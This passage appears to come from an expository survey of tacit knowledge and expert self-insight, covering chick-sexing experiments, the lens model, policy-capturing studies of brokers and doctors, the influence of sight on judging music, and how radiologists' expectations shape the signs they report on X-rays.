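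*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises two further objections. First, it is odd for a robot's abilities to change what kind of knowledge a human cyclist has, as they do when Collins says that cycling is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot might ride by the formula. Second, the scientists who copied the short wire without noticing it were not responding to its length, so it is doubtful whether they *knew* anything about it. The same doubt applies to the radiologist if the asymmetry he responds to is not a valid cue.

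### Three classes of unsaid knowledge

The puzzle about the robot goes away if one specifies who can't say the thing. A cyclist may be unable to state a formula that a physicist can. Someone writing criteria needs to know whether the expert could supply the missing item, whether an observer could, and whether a reader could then use it.

| Class | Why it goes unsaid | Evidence that would place a case here |
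|---|---|---|
| Knowledge not yet said | Nobody asked, or the expert kept it back or thought it too obvious to mention | The expert names the cue when someone asks a specific question, and changing the cue changes her verdicts |
| Knowledge this expert cannot say but an observer could | She relies on the cue without noticing it | She omits or denies the cue even under direct questioning, but changing it changes her verdicts, and an observer can describe it well enough for others to use |
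| Knowledge no list could carry | Applying the list correctly takes the very ability it was supposed to convey | People who study the best available list still disagree with her about new cases, while people who train on many examples with feedback come to agree |

In each case, the cue must also be valid for its use to count as knowledge.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes an example of knowledge that had not yet been put into words. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, and nobody in the West could match their measurements. A group in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after a Moscow physicist had worked in their laboratory. By watching him, they learned to hang the crystal from a much shorter thread and to save time by pumping out less air before trial runs. He could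 presumably have told them both things, but a published report would be unlikely to mention the air pressure in trial runs, and the Glasgow group didn't know to ask.

Showing that no list could convey something an expert knows is much harder, because the evidence consists of lists that have failed, and someone might still write a better one. A list might also fail because it contains more cues than a person can keep in mind, in which case a computer could use it. Researchers can estimate how much the available criteria leave out, for instance by measuring an articulability gap, but a gap today doesn't prove that it can't be closed. The claim that an expert *cannot* name a cue is also provisional, since interviewers have developed better methods than just asking.

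### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as soon as possible, because males eat expensive feed and lay no eggs. Professional sexers look at a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. They sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy.

Chicken sexing has a reputation for being inexplicable. One inquirer quoted in Canadian Poultry Magazine had heard that only a few Japanese people with "an extra sense of the power of deduction" could do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* quotes a sexer from Horsey's paper who recalls a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

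In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tested how much of the skill could be written on a sheet of paper. Biederman, a psychologist, had looked at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. In the areas he circled, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the shapes, and Carlson agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

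Their instruction sheet explained how to find the bump. It described a male's as round, "like a ball or watermelon", and a female's as either flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. It included drawings of each.

Thirty-six students and academics with no experience sorted the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Half the participants then spent about a minute reading the sheet, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a different order, without having received any feedback. Five professionals also sorted the pictures. Because the set contained many rare and difficult types, Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated the accuracy they would expect if each type appeared as often as it does in ordinary flocks.

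| | Accuracy on the 18 pictures | Expected accuracy with ordinary frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.0% to 54.1%, among novices who saw the pictures twice without the sheet, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The novices who read the sheet also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

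The professionals were not actually worse than novices at sexing chicks. None of them had seen such pictures before, and with a live chick they can press on the bump to see how its shape changes. One photograph made a female's concave bump look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. The novices also had not been trained to hold a chick and open its vent, which takes considerable dexterity.

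A more serious limitation is that the researchers worked out the rule with the help of the same pictures they used in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the sheet would work on other chicks. It also doesn't prove that the professionals use the convex shape as a cue. The high correlation suggests that they do, but only an experiment that varied the shape could confirm it.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that the whole skill is beyond words. The sexers seem to have been close to stating much of it themselves. They said they looked at the bump, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". They had trained by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and none remembered seeing simple diagrams. Carlson could point to the right place, but an outsider had to describe the contrast clearly. The main cue therefore falls somewhere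 between knowledge that the expert has not yet stated and knowledge that only an observer could state.

The sheet doesn't account for the rest of the skill. Sexers estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their peak of over 99%. They spent much of that time learning rare "types". One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. The simple contrast may not be visible in these types, and sexers may rely on features that matter only for a particular type. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed up the learning. If it worked, it would show that the rest of the skill can be taught with pictures, though not necessarily with words.

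Chick sexing is also unusually well suited to a list. There are only two possible answers, and a single cue settles most cases. That cue is a shape that people already have words for and can recognise from almost any angle. Biederman and Shiffrar acknowledge that some tasks may offer no such contrast and would require people to weigh many cues together. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they could also cut it open and look, a check that connoisseurs rarely have.

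## Inferring an expert's cues and comparing them with the expert's account

A chick sexer can point to the one shape that settles most cases, but many other judgments depend on a dozen cues at once, and pointing to them doesn't show how much each one counts. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, retells a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. Asked why he took a shadow for a secondary tumour, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" Slovic contrasts him with experts who list dozens of factors and give an elaborate rationale for each, but may still not be describing what they do.

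Psychologists infer from an expert's verdicts how much weight the expert gives each cue, a method called policy capturing. They then compare these weights with the expert's own account.

### The lens model

Most of this work starts from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that people often can't observe what they want to know, such as how long a patient will live, and have to infer it from cues that are only loosely connected with it. Brunswik compared this to a lens. The unknown fact gives rise to many cues, as light spreads out from an object, and the judge combines them into a single judgment, as a lens focuses light.

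*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the lens model with a study by Einhorn. Three pathologists examined 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated how severe each case was. In the model, nine features of the slides sit between the number of months each patient survived and the pathologist's rating. The ratings had practically no correlation with survival (−0.001).

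That figure doesn't show whether the pathologists relied on the wrong features, applied the right ones inconsistently, or used features that are only weakly related to survival. According to *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, Hammond, Hursch and Todd, along with Tucker, developed an equation that separates these possibilities.

It begins with two regressions on the same list of cues $X_1, \dots, X_k$, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out in a similar form. One predicts the true value $Y_e$ and the other predicts the judgment $Y_s$:

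$$Y_e = \sum_{j} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The $\beta$s are weights, which the regression chooses so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the true value or the judgment. The $\varepsilon$s are whatever is left over. In a regression of this kind the leftovers have no correlation with the listed cues. The judge's leftover therefore can't correlate with the weighted sum that predicts the truth, and the leftover in the truth can't correlate with the weighted sum that predicts the judge. So a judgment can correlate with the truth in only two ways, through agreement between the two weighted sums or through agreement between the two leftovers:

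$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- $R_e$, task predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It is low when the listed cues reveal little.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts *them*. Researchers call it consistency, though a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same case can still have a low $R_s$ if she relies on cues that are not on the list.
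- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it is high when the judge weights the listed cues much as the facts would warrant.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two leftovers.

Take a good judge in a fairly predictable field, with $R_e = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.9$, $G = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$. Then

$$r = 0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times \sqrt{0.36} \times \sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.684 + 0.052 \approx 0.74$$

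Nearly all of this judge's success comes from the listed cues. If she applied her own weights perfectly consistently, $R_s$ would be 1 and she would reach 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This is why a formula fitted to a judge's verdicts can do slightly better than the judge.

### What the leftovers can reveal

The term $C$ matters most for unstated cues. Suppose one of the pathologists responds to the texture of the tissue, which is not among the nine features but does predict survival. Her ratings will be harsher than the nine features predict for the same patients who die sooner than those features predict. What the features leave unexplained in her ratings is then correlated with what they leave unexplained in survival, so $C$ differs from zero. If texture affects her ratings but is unrelated to survival, $R_s$ falls and $C$ stays near zero. In principle, a researcher can therefore detect that a judge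 is using a valid cue missing from the list before anyone has named it.

A high $C$ can also arise when the judge uses only the listed cues but combines them in a valid way that no weighted sum can express, for instance by attending to one feature only when another is present. A high $C$ therefore shows that something is missing from the list or the sum, but not what it is.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that $C$ averaged only 0.08 in earlier research, and they left it out of their own analysis for that reason. This low average is weak evidence that experts know very little beyond a weighted list, because in many of the studies they reviewed, the judges saw only a written profile of the listed cues. A loan officer who reads seven figures about a company can't respond to its director's manner. Those studies could have found valid combinations of cues, but they had almost no chance of finding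 valid cues that nobody had listed.

### Policy capturing

Policy capturing uses only the judge's side of the lens, so it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. A typical study of self-insight goes like this:

1. Choose the cues, often with an expert's help.
2. Write descriptions of many cases in which those cues vary.
3. Have the expert judge every case.
4. Fit weights to the judgments.
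5. Ask the expert how much each cue counted, for example by dividing 100 points among them.
6. Compare the two sets of weights.

The study of Plymouth doctors who overestimated the influence of family history had this design. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a thesis from the same university, examines why such mismatches occur. The family doctors in its experiments had twelve or thirteen cues for each patient, and about four of them influenced the average doctor. The doctors' stated weights were more alike than the weights Harries fitted to their decisions. The doctors may have all learned the same account of good practice and then practised in different ways, and Harries found support for the idea that their stated weights partly reflect an ideal.

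She also found a less obvious reason in an experiment where doctors saw a piece of information only if they chose to uncover it. The weights they stated matched how often they looked at each cue more closely than how much it changed their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's family history but seldom acts on it could sincerely say that it matters to her, and her statement would accurately describe what she reads.

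Policy capturing is much better at detecting when experts name a cue they don't use than when they fail to mention one they do. If researchers construct the cases and leave out a cue that an expert normally relies on, they can't detect her reliance on it. The expert also usually sees the full list of cues when she states her weights, so she is unlikely to forget one. The design therefore partly explains why so many studies find experts overstating the number of cues they use and so few find them omitting one.

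### Two stockbrokers

Slovic's study of stockbrokers shows how much a conclusion about an expert's self-insight can depend on how it is calculated. The study involved two young brokers, each with about three years' experience. Slovic asked Broker A for the fewest factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker chose 11 from Standard & Poor's reports, including the company's prospects for the coming year, its dividend yield and the trend in the number of shares traded. He had an elaborate rationale for each one.

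Slovic reduced every factor to two levels, such as "high" and "low". Eleven such factors give $2^{11}$ = 2,048 possible companies, so he used one in sixteen, or 128 imaginary companies, in a selection balanced so that each factor varied independently of the others. Over three weeks the brokers rated each stock from 1, a strong recommendation not to buy, to 9, a strong recommendation to buy. The task took Broker A ten and a half hours and Broker B about nine.

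Broker A had recruited Broker B because he thought they chose stocks in a similar way. Their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

Six of the 11 factors had a statistically significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings:

| Factor | Change in his average rating | Share of the variance in his ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects | 2.17 | 33.4% |
| Price/earnings ratio | 1.64 | 19.0% |
| Quarterly earnings trend | 1.49 | 15.6% |
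| Trend in recent low prices | 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Past year's performance | 0.43 | 1.3% |
| Profit margin trend | 0.36 | 0.9% |

Slovic thought it noteworthy that the rest did so little, since the broker had chosen all 11 as the most important, and suggested that the broker may have found it too hard to use them all at once. But four of the other five did affect his ratings in combination with another factor. Dividend yield made almost no difference on average because a high yield raised his rating when profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising. Only the number of shares outstanding had no significant effect, alone or in combination. Eleven factors make 55 pairs, so two or three pairs would look significant by chance, and some of the six combinations Slovic found for Broker A may be flukes. Two of them seem more reliable because they appeared in almost the same form in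 Broker B's ratings. Both involved the volume of trading and the direction of the price, which many analysts say must be read together.

When Slovic showed Broker A a graph of the pattern for dividend yield, the broker readily explained it. He said that a good company with rising margins doesn't usually pay a large dividend, so a high yield suggests that the company isn't putting enough money into growth. That sounds like real knowledge, and a list of 11 weights would not contain it. But he gave this explanation after seeing the graph, so we can't tell whether he could have stated the rule beforehand.

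After rating, the brokers divided 100 points among the factors according to how much they thought each had counted. Slovic compared their points with two measures of importance, both of which also accounted for the combinations. The first was the size of the change in the average rating when a factor switched levels. The second was the share of variance, which grows roughly with the square of that change. Broker A's points were extremely close to the fitted weights by the first measure, and Broker B's were less accurate. Both brokers' points were far off by the second measure.

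Shares of variance exaggerate the differences between factors because they depend on the squares of the effects. Near-term prospects moved Broker A's ratings about five times as far as the past year's performance did, but accounted for about 26 times as much of the variance. If he had given the two factors points in a ratio of five to one, he would have looked accurate when judged by the size of the effects but badly mistaken when judged by the shares of variance.

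Slovic argued that the first measure is better to the extent that one thinks experts should have some insight into their own weighting. But this assumes part of what the comparison was supposed to test. A more convincing reason to prefer the first measure is that a person dividing up 100 points is probably thinking of how far each factor moves the rating, not of squares.

The choice of measure also affects an old dispute about whether experts weigh cues separately (linear judgment) or interpret each cue in light of the others (configural judgment). Combinations of factors accounted for about 7% of the variance in Broker A's ratings, but 27% of the total when Slovic added up the sizes of the effects.

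We can't learn much about brokers in general from two of them, and because the companies were imaginary, no later share price could show whether either man was right. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) presented a further experiment in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, but asked readers to treat it as an illustration of the method because its sample and cases were limited.

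### What fitted weights can get wrong

Studies of self-insight usually assume that the fitted weights correctly describe how the judge used the cues, and treat any mismatch with the judge's account as the judge's error. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that the researcher and the judge are both trying to reconstruct the same process, and that either can fail. He demonstrated this with a formula that used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he analysed the formula's predictions with the same regression he had applied to human judges, only five of the seven cues were significant. A judge who had used all seven cues and accurately reported doing so would therefore have appeared to overstate the number by two.

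Correlation between cues is one source of such errors. Suppose an admissions tutor sees each applicant's exam marks and a teacher's prediction of those marks. If the two nearly always rise and fall together, ratings based only on the marks will look almost the same as ratings based only on the predictions. The split of weight between the two cues in the fitted model may then be more or less arbitrary, and a few different applicants could reverse which cue gets the larger weight.

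A balanced design like Slovic's solves that problem but risks producing cases that experts never meet. Slovic checked with Broker A that no combination of factors would make a company seem unreal. Written cases can also change how people judge. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, nurses assessed patients' risk from written descriptions and from lifelike physical simulations. They were just as consistent with the simulated patients, but their $G$ was lower, which means they weighted the signs less appropriately. Weights that researchers fit to written cases may therefore not describe how the same nurses judge risk on a ward.

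Combinations of cues are another difficulty, because a plain weighted sum has no place for them. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reanalysed judgments that Paul Meehl had collected in the 1950s. Thirteen staff psychologists and 16 trainees had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Ganzach added one term to the usual sum:

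$$Y = a + \sum_i b_i X_i + c\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Z_i - \bar{Z})^2}$$

$Y$ is the rating, the $X_i$ are the scores and the $Z_i$ are the same scores on a common scale. The last term measures how unequal a patient's scores are. A patient who scores 1 on each of two equally important scales has the same average as one who scores 2 and 0, so a plain sum gives them the same rating. The last term is zero for the first patient and $1.41c$ for the second. If $c$ is positive, the clinician gives the worst score more weight.

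The average value of $c$ was 0.162 for the staff psychologists and 0.105 for the trainees, a statistically significant difference. Earlier analyses of the same data had found no systematic difference between the two groups, and Ganzach found that they hardly differed in how they weighted the individual scales. The more experienced clinicians differed in how they combined the scores, which a list of weights would not show. Yet the extra term raised the share of variance that the model explained by only about one percentage point, to an average of 58%, so a researcher who cared only about the model's fit could easily have left it out.

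The experienced clinicians' habit did not make them more accurate than the trainees. Their ratings correlated with the hospital's diagnosis at 0.285, and the trainees' at 0.281. Ganzach couldn't determine whether giving the worst scores extra weight was sound, because the test had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a benefit.

Finally, some judges don't add cues up. A doctor might look first at a patient's cholesterol, stop there if it is low, and consider age only if it is high. A regression would still produce a weight for each cue, but if a researcher asked this doctor to divide 100 points between the two, no split would describe how she decides. When Rakow and his colleagues showed mental health practitioners descriptions of different ways of deciding, many chose one in which they looked at different information for different cases or decided on the basis of a single cue.

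These objections don't explain every mismatch. Harries considered whether the doctors' apparent lack of self-insight came from linear modelling, but rejected that explanation after reanalysing her data.

### Recognising one's own weights

A poor match between stated and fitted weights might also mean that people know their own policy but can't express it as numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people can recognise their own weights among other people's. Studies that ask people to state their weights as points may therefore underestimate self-insight.

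Recognition is also an easier test to pass, because someone who knows she is unusual in ignoring price could pick out her own weights by that feature alone, without knowing the rest. And the finding may not extend to professionals. Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asked 32 British family doctors to find their own policy in a set that included their colleagues'. The doctors were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their decisions. In her thesis, Harries had already rejected the idea that the doctors had self-insight they could not state.

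### People who report their weights accurately

The best evidence that people know how they weigh cues comes from an experiment that allowed for different ways of deciding. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed that everyone decides by adding up weighted attributes, and so probably misjudged how much people know about their choices. Their results also challenge Nisbett and Wilson's influential view that people are largely unaware of what determines most of their choices.

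The data came from 1,144 members of the American public across five studies. Of these, 723 made 100 choices each, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, the participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, and said whether they had used them.

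Morris and colleagues then fitted several models to each person's choices. The full weighted sum best described the choices of only 40% of participants. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

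About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The average for films was 0.52. The correlation can also be high when people report using cues they didn't use. If a person's fitted weights for five cues are 60, 30, 10, 0 and 0, and she reports 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, the correlation is 0.93, even though she gave a quarter of her points to cues she never used. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

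The remaining 421 participants were observers, who each saw all of one other person's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below what people achieved for themselves. This suggests that people don't infer their weights only from watching their own choices. But people also remember past choices that the observers never saw, so the result doesn't prove introspection.

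These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision-making researchers and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three researchers predicted 0.80 or higher.

The members of the public did better than the Plymouth doctors, although both groups chose or judged from cues in plain view. Several differences could explain this, but nobody has tested which of them matters. Doctors learn which risk factors should count, whereas nobody had taught the members of the public what they ought to care about in a kitchen. The members of the public were also choosing what they liked, so no answer was wrong, and they were told at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices.

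The participants were not experts, and every attribute they could use was labeled in the table. There were no photographs, for example, whose lighting could have swayed them. The experiments show that people can often say how much listed cues counted, but not whether they would notice the influence of an unlisted one. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that influences are harder to notice when nobody has spelled them out.

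### Judging musicians with the sound off

In music competitions, the stated criterion is sound, and the performers' appearance is usually not listed. Chia-Jung Tsay's *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013) became famous for suggesting that appearance matters more than sound. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez summarise her experiments and the attempts to repeat them in *When eyes outvote ears* (2026).

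Tsay took six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical music competitions and asked people to guess which finalist had won. When participants could choose the kind of recording they would judge from, with a bonus for correct guesses, 58.5% chose sound alone. In later experiments, Tsay assigned the recordings. People who only heard the music did no better than chance, and often worse. People who watched silent video picked the winner nearly half the time, and professional musicians showed the same pattern. Even when Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, participants identified 48.8% of the winners.

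In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated the experiment with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips. People again guessed best from silent video, though the advantage was smaller. The researchers then changed the clips and asked people to choose between two performers instead of three. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses in these experiments, in two of Tsay's, and in a new one by Vogt and colleagues.

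| Experiment | Chance | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, people with little experience of classical music | 33.3 | 28.8 | 46.4 | 35.4 |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 33.3 | 25.7 | 47.0 | 29.5 |
| Mehr and colleagues, nearly the same clips | 33.3 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips of winner and runner-up | 50 | 44.6 | 51.1 | 42.6 |
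| Mehr and colleagues, winner and a player eliminated earlier | 50 | 68.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Vogt and colleagues, violin semi-finals | 33.3 | 35.1 | 50.5 | 38.0 |

Mehr and colleagues conclude that the original effect is real but too fragile to support general claims about how people judge music. When the players differed more in quality, listeners could hear the difference and silent video was useless. Consistent with this, a commentary in The Conversation had suggested that looks may matter mainly when the choice is hard. One of Tsay's later experiments conflicts with that suggestion. When she paired leading orchestras with regional or university ones, people who only listened were still at chance, while people who watched silent video chose correctly 64.3% of the time.

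Mehr and colleagues also noticed that the original clips differed in camera angle and in how much of the audience was visible. Vogt and colleagues addressed this with clips of players performing the same passage under similar camera work, and the advantage of silent video returned. But their 104 participants judged clips from only four competitions, so one or two unusually expressive winners could have strongly influenced the result.

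Even if silent viewers can reliably pick the winners, the experiments don't show whether the jurors were influenced by what they saw, because nobody changed what the jurors saw. Jurors may reward an impressive manner without realising it. Or better musicians may move with more assurance, so their movements are a valid cue to how well they play, and a jury that judged only the sound would often choose the same winners.

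The results for video *with* sound also count against Tsay's conclusion that people "depend primarily on visual information". If viewers relied mainly on what they saw, adding the sound should have made little difference. In her experiments it brought their accuracy back down to chance, so they must have been responding to the music as well. Her participants were wrong about which recording would help them guess a jury's decision from six seconds of playing, but a mistake about which cues are valid for such an odd task doesn't show that they misdescribe how they judge a concert.

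Other experiments provide better evidence that sight affects the judgment of music. Vogt and colleagues describe one in which researchers paired the sound of one piano performance with the video of another and found that the pianist's gestures could change how expressive the sound seemed. They also cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 1,298 participants, in which seeing the performer as well as hearing the music shifted ratings by about half a standard deviation. Many listeners therefore use appearance as a cue, including when they are rating the performance itself rather than guessing who won.

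## When the verdict comes before the reasons

In most studies of self-insight, the researcher decides what the cues are. A doctor is told that a patient's cholesterol is high, for example, and only has to decide how much that matters. Radiologists, examiners and connoisseurs must also judge for themselves whether a cue is present, such as whether there is a shadow on a scan or whether an argument is coherent. By then they may already have a verdict in mind.

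This allows a kind of error that comparing stated and fitted weights would miss. Slovic's stockbrokers could misjudge how much a high dividend counted, but they could hardly be wrong about whether the dividend was high. A radiologist may know exactly how much weight she gives to thickened airway walls and still see thickening because she already suspects the disease that causes it. Her finding then seems to support the diagnosis, even though it came partly from her suspicion. An examiner who decides on a grade before scoring an essay criterion by criterion can make the same error.

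### Reading an X-ray with a diagnosis in mind

In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) tested this with chest X-rays of children. Half the children had bronchiolitis, a viral illness that inflames the small airways. Radiologists look for five signs of it: overinflated lungs, thickened airway walls, streaks around the centre of the lung, partial collapse, and patches full of fluid or pus. Other diseases can cause each of these signs.

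In a preliminary experiment, three leading children's radiologists in Toronto marked each of five signs as present, absent or equivocal on 50 films, and did so again a week later. Nobody told them anything about the children or asked for a diagnosis. Their markings often changed between readings, and the signs tended to change together. In 25 cases a radiologist changed four of the five signs, and in 20 of those all four moved the same way, towards disease or towards health. If each sign had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, that would have happened about three times. The radiologists seem to have formed a view of the whole film and marked the doubtful signs to fit it. But a radiologist who was more willing to report any sign on one of the two days would produce a similar pattern.

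The next experiment ruled that out by varying what the radiologists expected. Four experts read the same 50 films, each with a one-line clinical history. For the 24 clear films, the history matched the child's condition. For each of the 26 difficult films, two experts were given "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing) and the other two "preoperative screen in a well child", regardless of the child's actual condition. The experts marked the five signs and rated the likelihood of bronchiolitis from −3 (definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). Four first-year trainees then did the same. The table gives the averages for the difficult films.

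| Child's actual condition | History on the envelope | Experts' rating | Trainees' rating | Signs experts reported | Signs trainees reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchiolitis | Ill | −0.83 | 0.27 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Bronchiolitis | Well | −1.37 | −1.12 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Normal | Ill | −0.80 | −0.57 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| Normal | Well | −1.84 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

A history of illness raised the ratings, which makes sense because a child with a fever and rapid breathing is more likely to have a lung infection. But it also raised the number of signs people reported by about half a sign per film, even though it couldn't change what the film showed. On difficult films of healthy children, experts reported twice as many signs when they had read that the child was ill.

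The experts did better than the trainees on the clear films, but Norman and colleagues found no evidence that experience protected them from the influence of the history. With four readers in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Some of the effect on experts may also have been a shift from "absent" to "equivocal". When only signs marked "present" were counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant for the experts alone, though it was for experts and trainees together.

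Norman and colleagues see no reason to think it improper for a patient's history to influence how a radiologist reads an image. A normal heart can look enlarged because the patient was at an angle to the machine, and much of a radiologist's skill is in deciding which odd appearances are real. Knowing the history helps with that, and outside psychology experiments the history is usually true. They still warn against explaining away every finding that doesn't fit, and they point out that some signs matter whatever the diagnosis. For example, a collapsed part of the lung may need physiotherapy.

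Their defence works well for a radiologist who gives a single overall opinion, but less well if somebody else then combines her findings with other evidence. Suppose the odds that a child has bronchiolitis start out even, a history of fever multiplies them by 4, and thickened airway walls on the film multiply them by 2. A doctor who reads the history of fever and the radiologist's report of thickening arrives at odds of 8 to 1. But if the radiologist reported thickening only because she had read about the fever, the doctor has counted the fever twice, and the odds should be 4 to 1. Norman and colleagues note that statistical models of diagnosis usually assume that findings were recorded with no diagnosis in mind.

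Family doctors may also interpret new evidence in light of an early diagnosis. In one experiment from *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 248 family doctors in England read short descriptions of patients, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then ask for up to seven more pieces of information, written to favour no diagnosis, and they rated how strongly each piece supported their first diagnosis. For every extra point of initial certainty, doctors rated this information about half a point more supportive on a ten-point scale.

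The list of suggestions had no consistent effect across the three experiments. In this one, doctors who saw it rated the new information as slightly *more* supportive of their own diagnosis, perhaps because they found that diagnosis on the list and felt reassured. In a later experiment, 18.9% of doctors changed their minds when the researchers took the most likely diagnosis off the list, compared with 9.4% when the list included it and 18.0% when there was no list.

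This is weaker evidence than the X-ray experiment, because nobody assigned the doctors' certainty at random. A doctor who tends to give high ratings might do so on both scales. The extra information was also less neutral than the researchers intended. Doctors who saw no list gave it an average rating of 7.29 as support for irritable bowel syndrome and 3.16 as support for bowel cancer. One item was that the patient had no blood in the stool, which counts somewhat against cancer, so some of these doctors may just have been interpreting the evidence correctly.

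### Reasons that a stranger could have guessed

The radiologists were reporting what they saw. Explaining *why* they reached a verdict is a further step. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) set out an influential theory that people explain their judgments largely by guesswork. They ask themselves what would plausibly lead to such a judgment, and answer from theories that most people around them share, rather than looking back at how they made it. On this view, their explanations are often right, but only because the theories are often right.

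In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgments with strangers' guesses. Women read a long file about a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a rating. The explanations and guesses correlated closely, at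 between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, both were accurate. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the women's explanations had almost no relation to what had influenced them, and the strangers' guesses were no more accurate.

Critics soon attacked both experiments. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests and had stated their theory in a way that no evidence could refute. When they reanalysed the study of the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women had access to their own thinking. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the results could reflect participants' ideas about what the experimenter wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

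The best-known objection to the stockings experiment is that the experimenters asked shoppers about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an argument by Smith and Miller. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right may follow the rule "prefer the new pair unless it is worse than the last one". If all the pairs are identical, this rule leads her to the pair on the right. She was comparing quality, as she said, and never thought about position. Newell and Shanks liken her to someone who views one flat a day for four days, takes the one she saw on Thursday, and truthfully denies that the day of the week influenced her.

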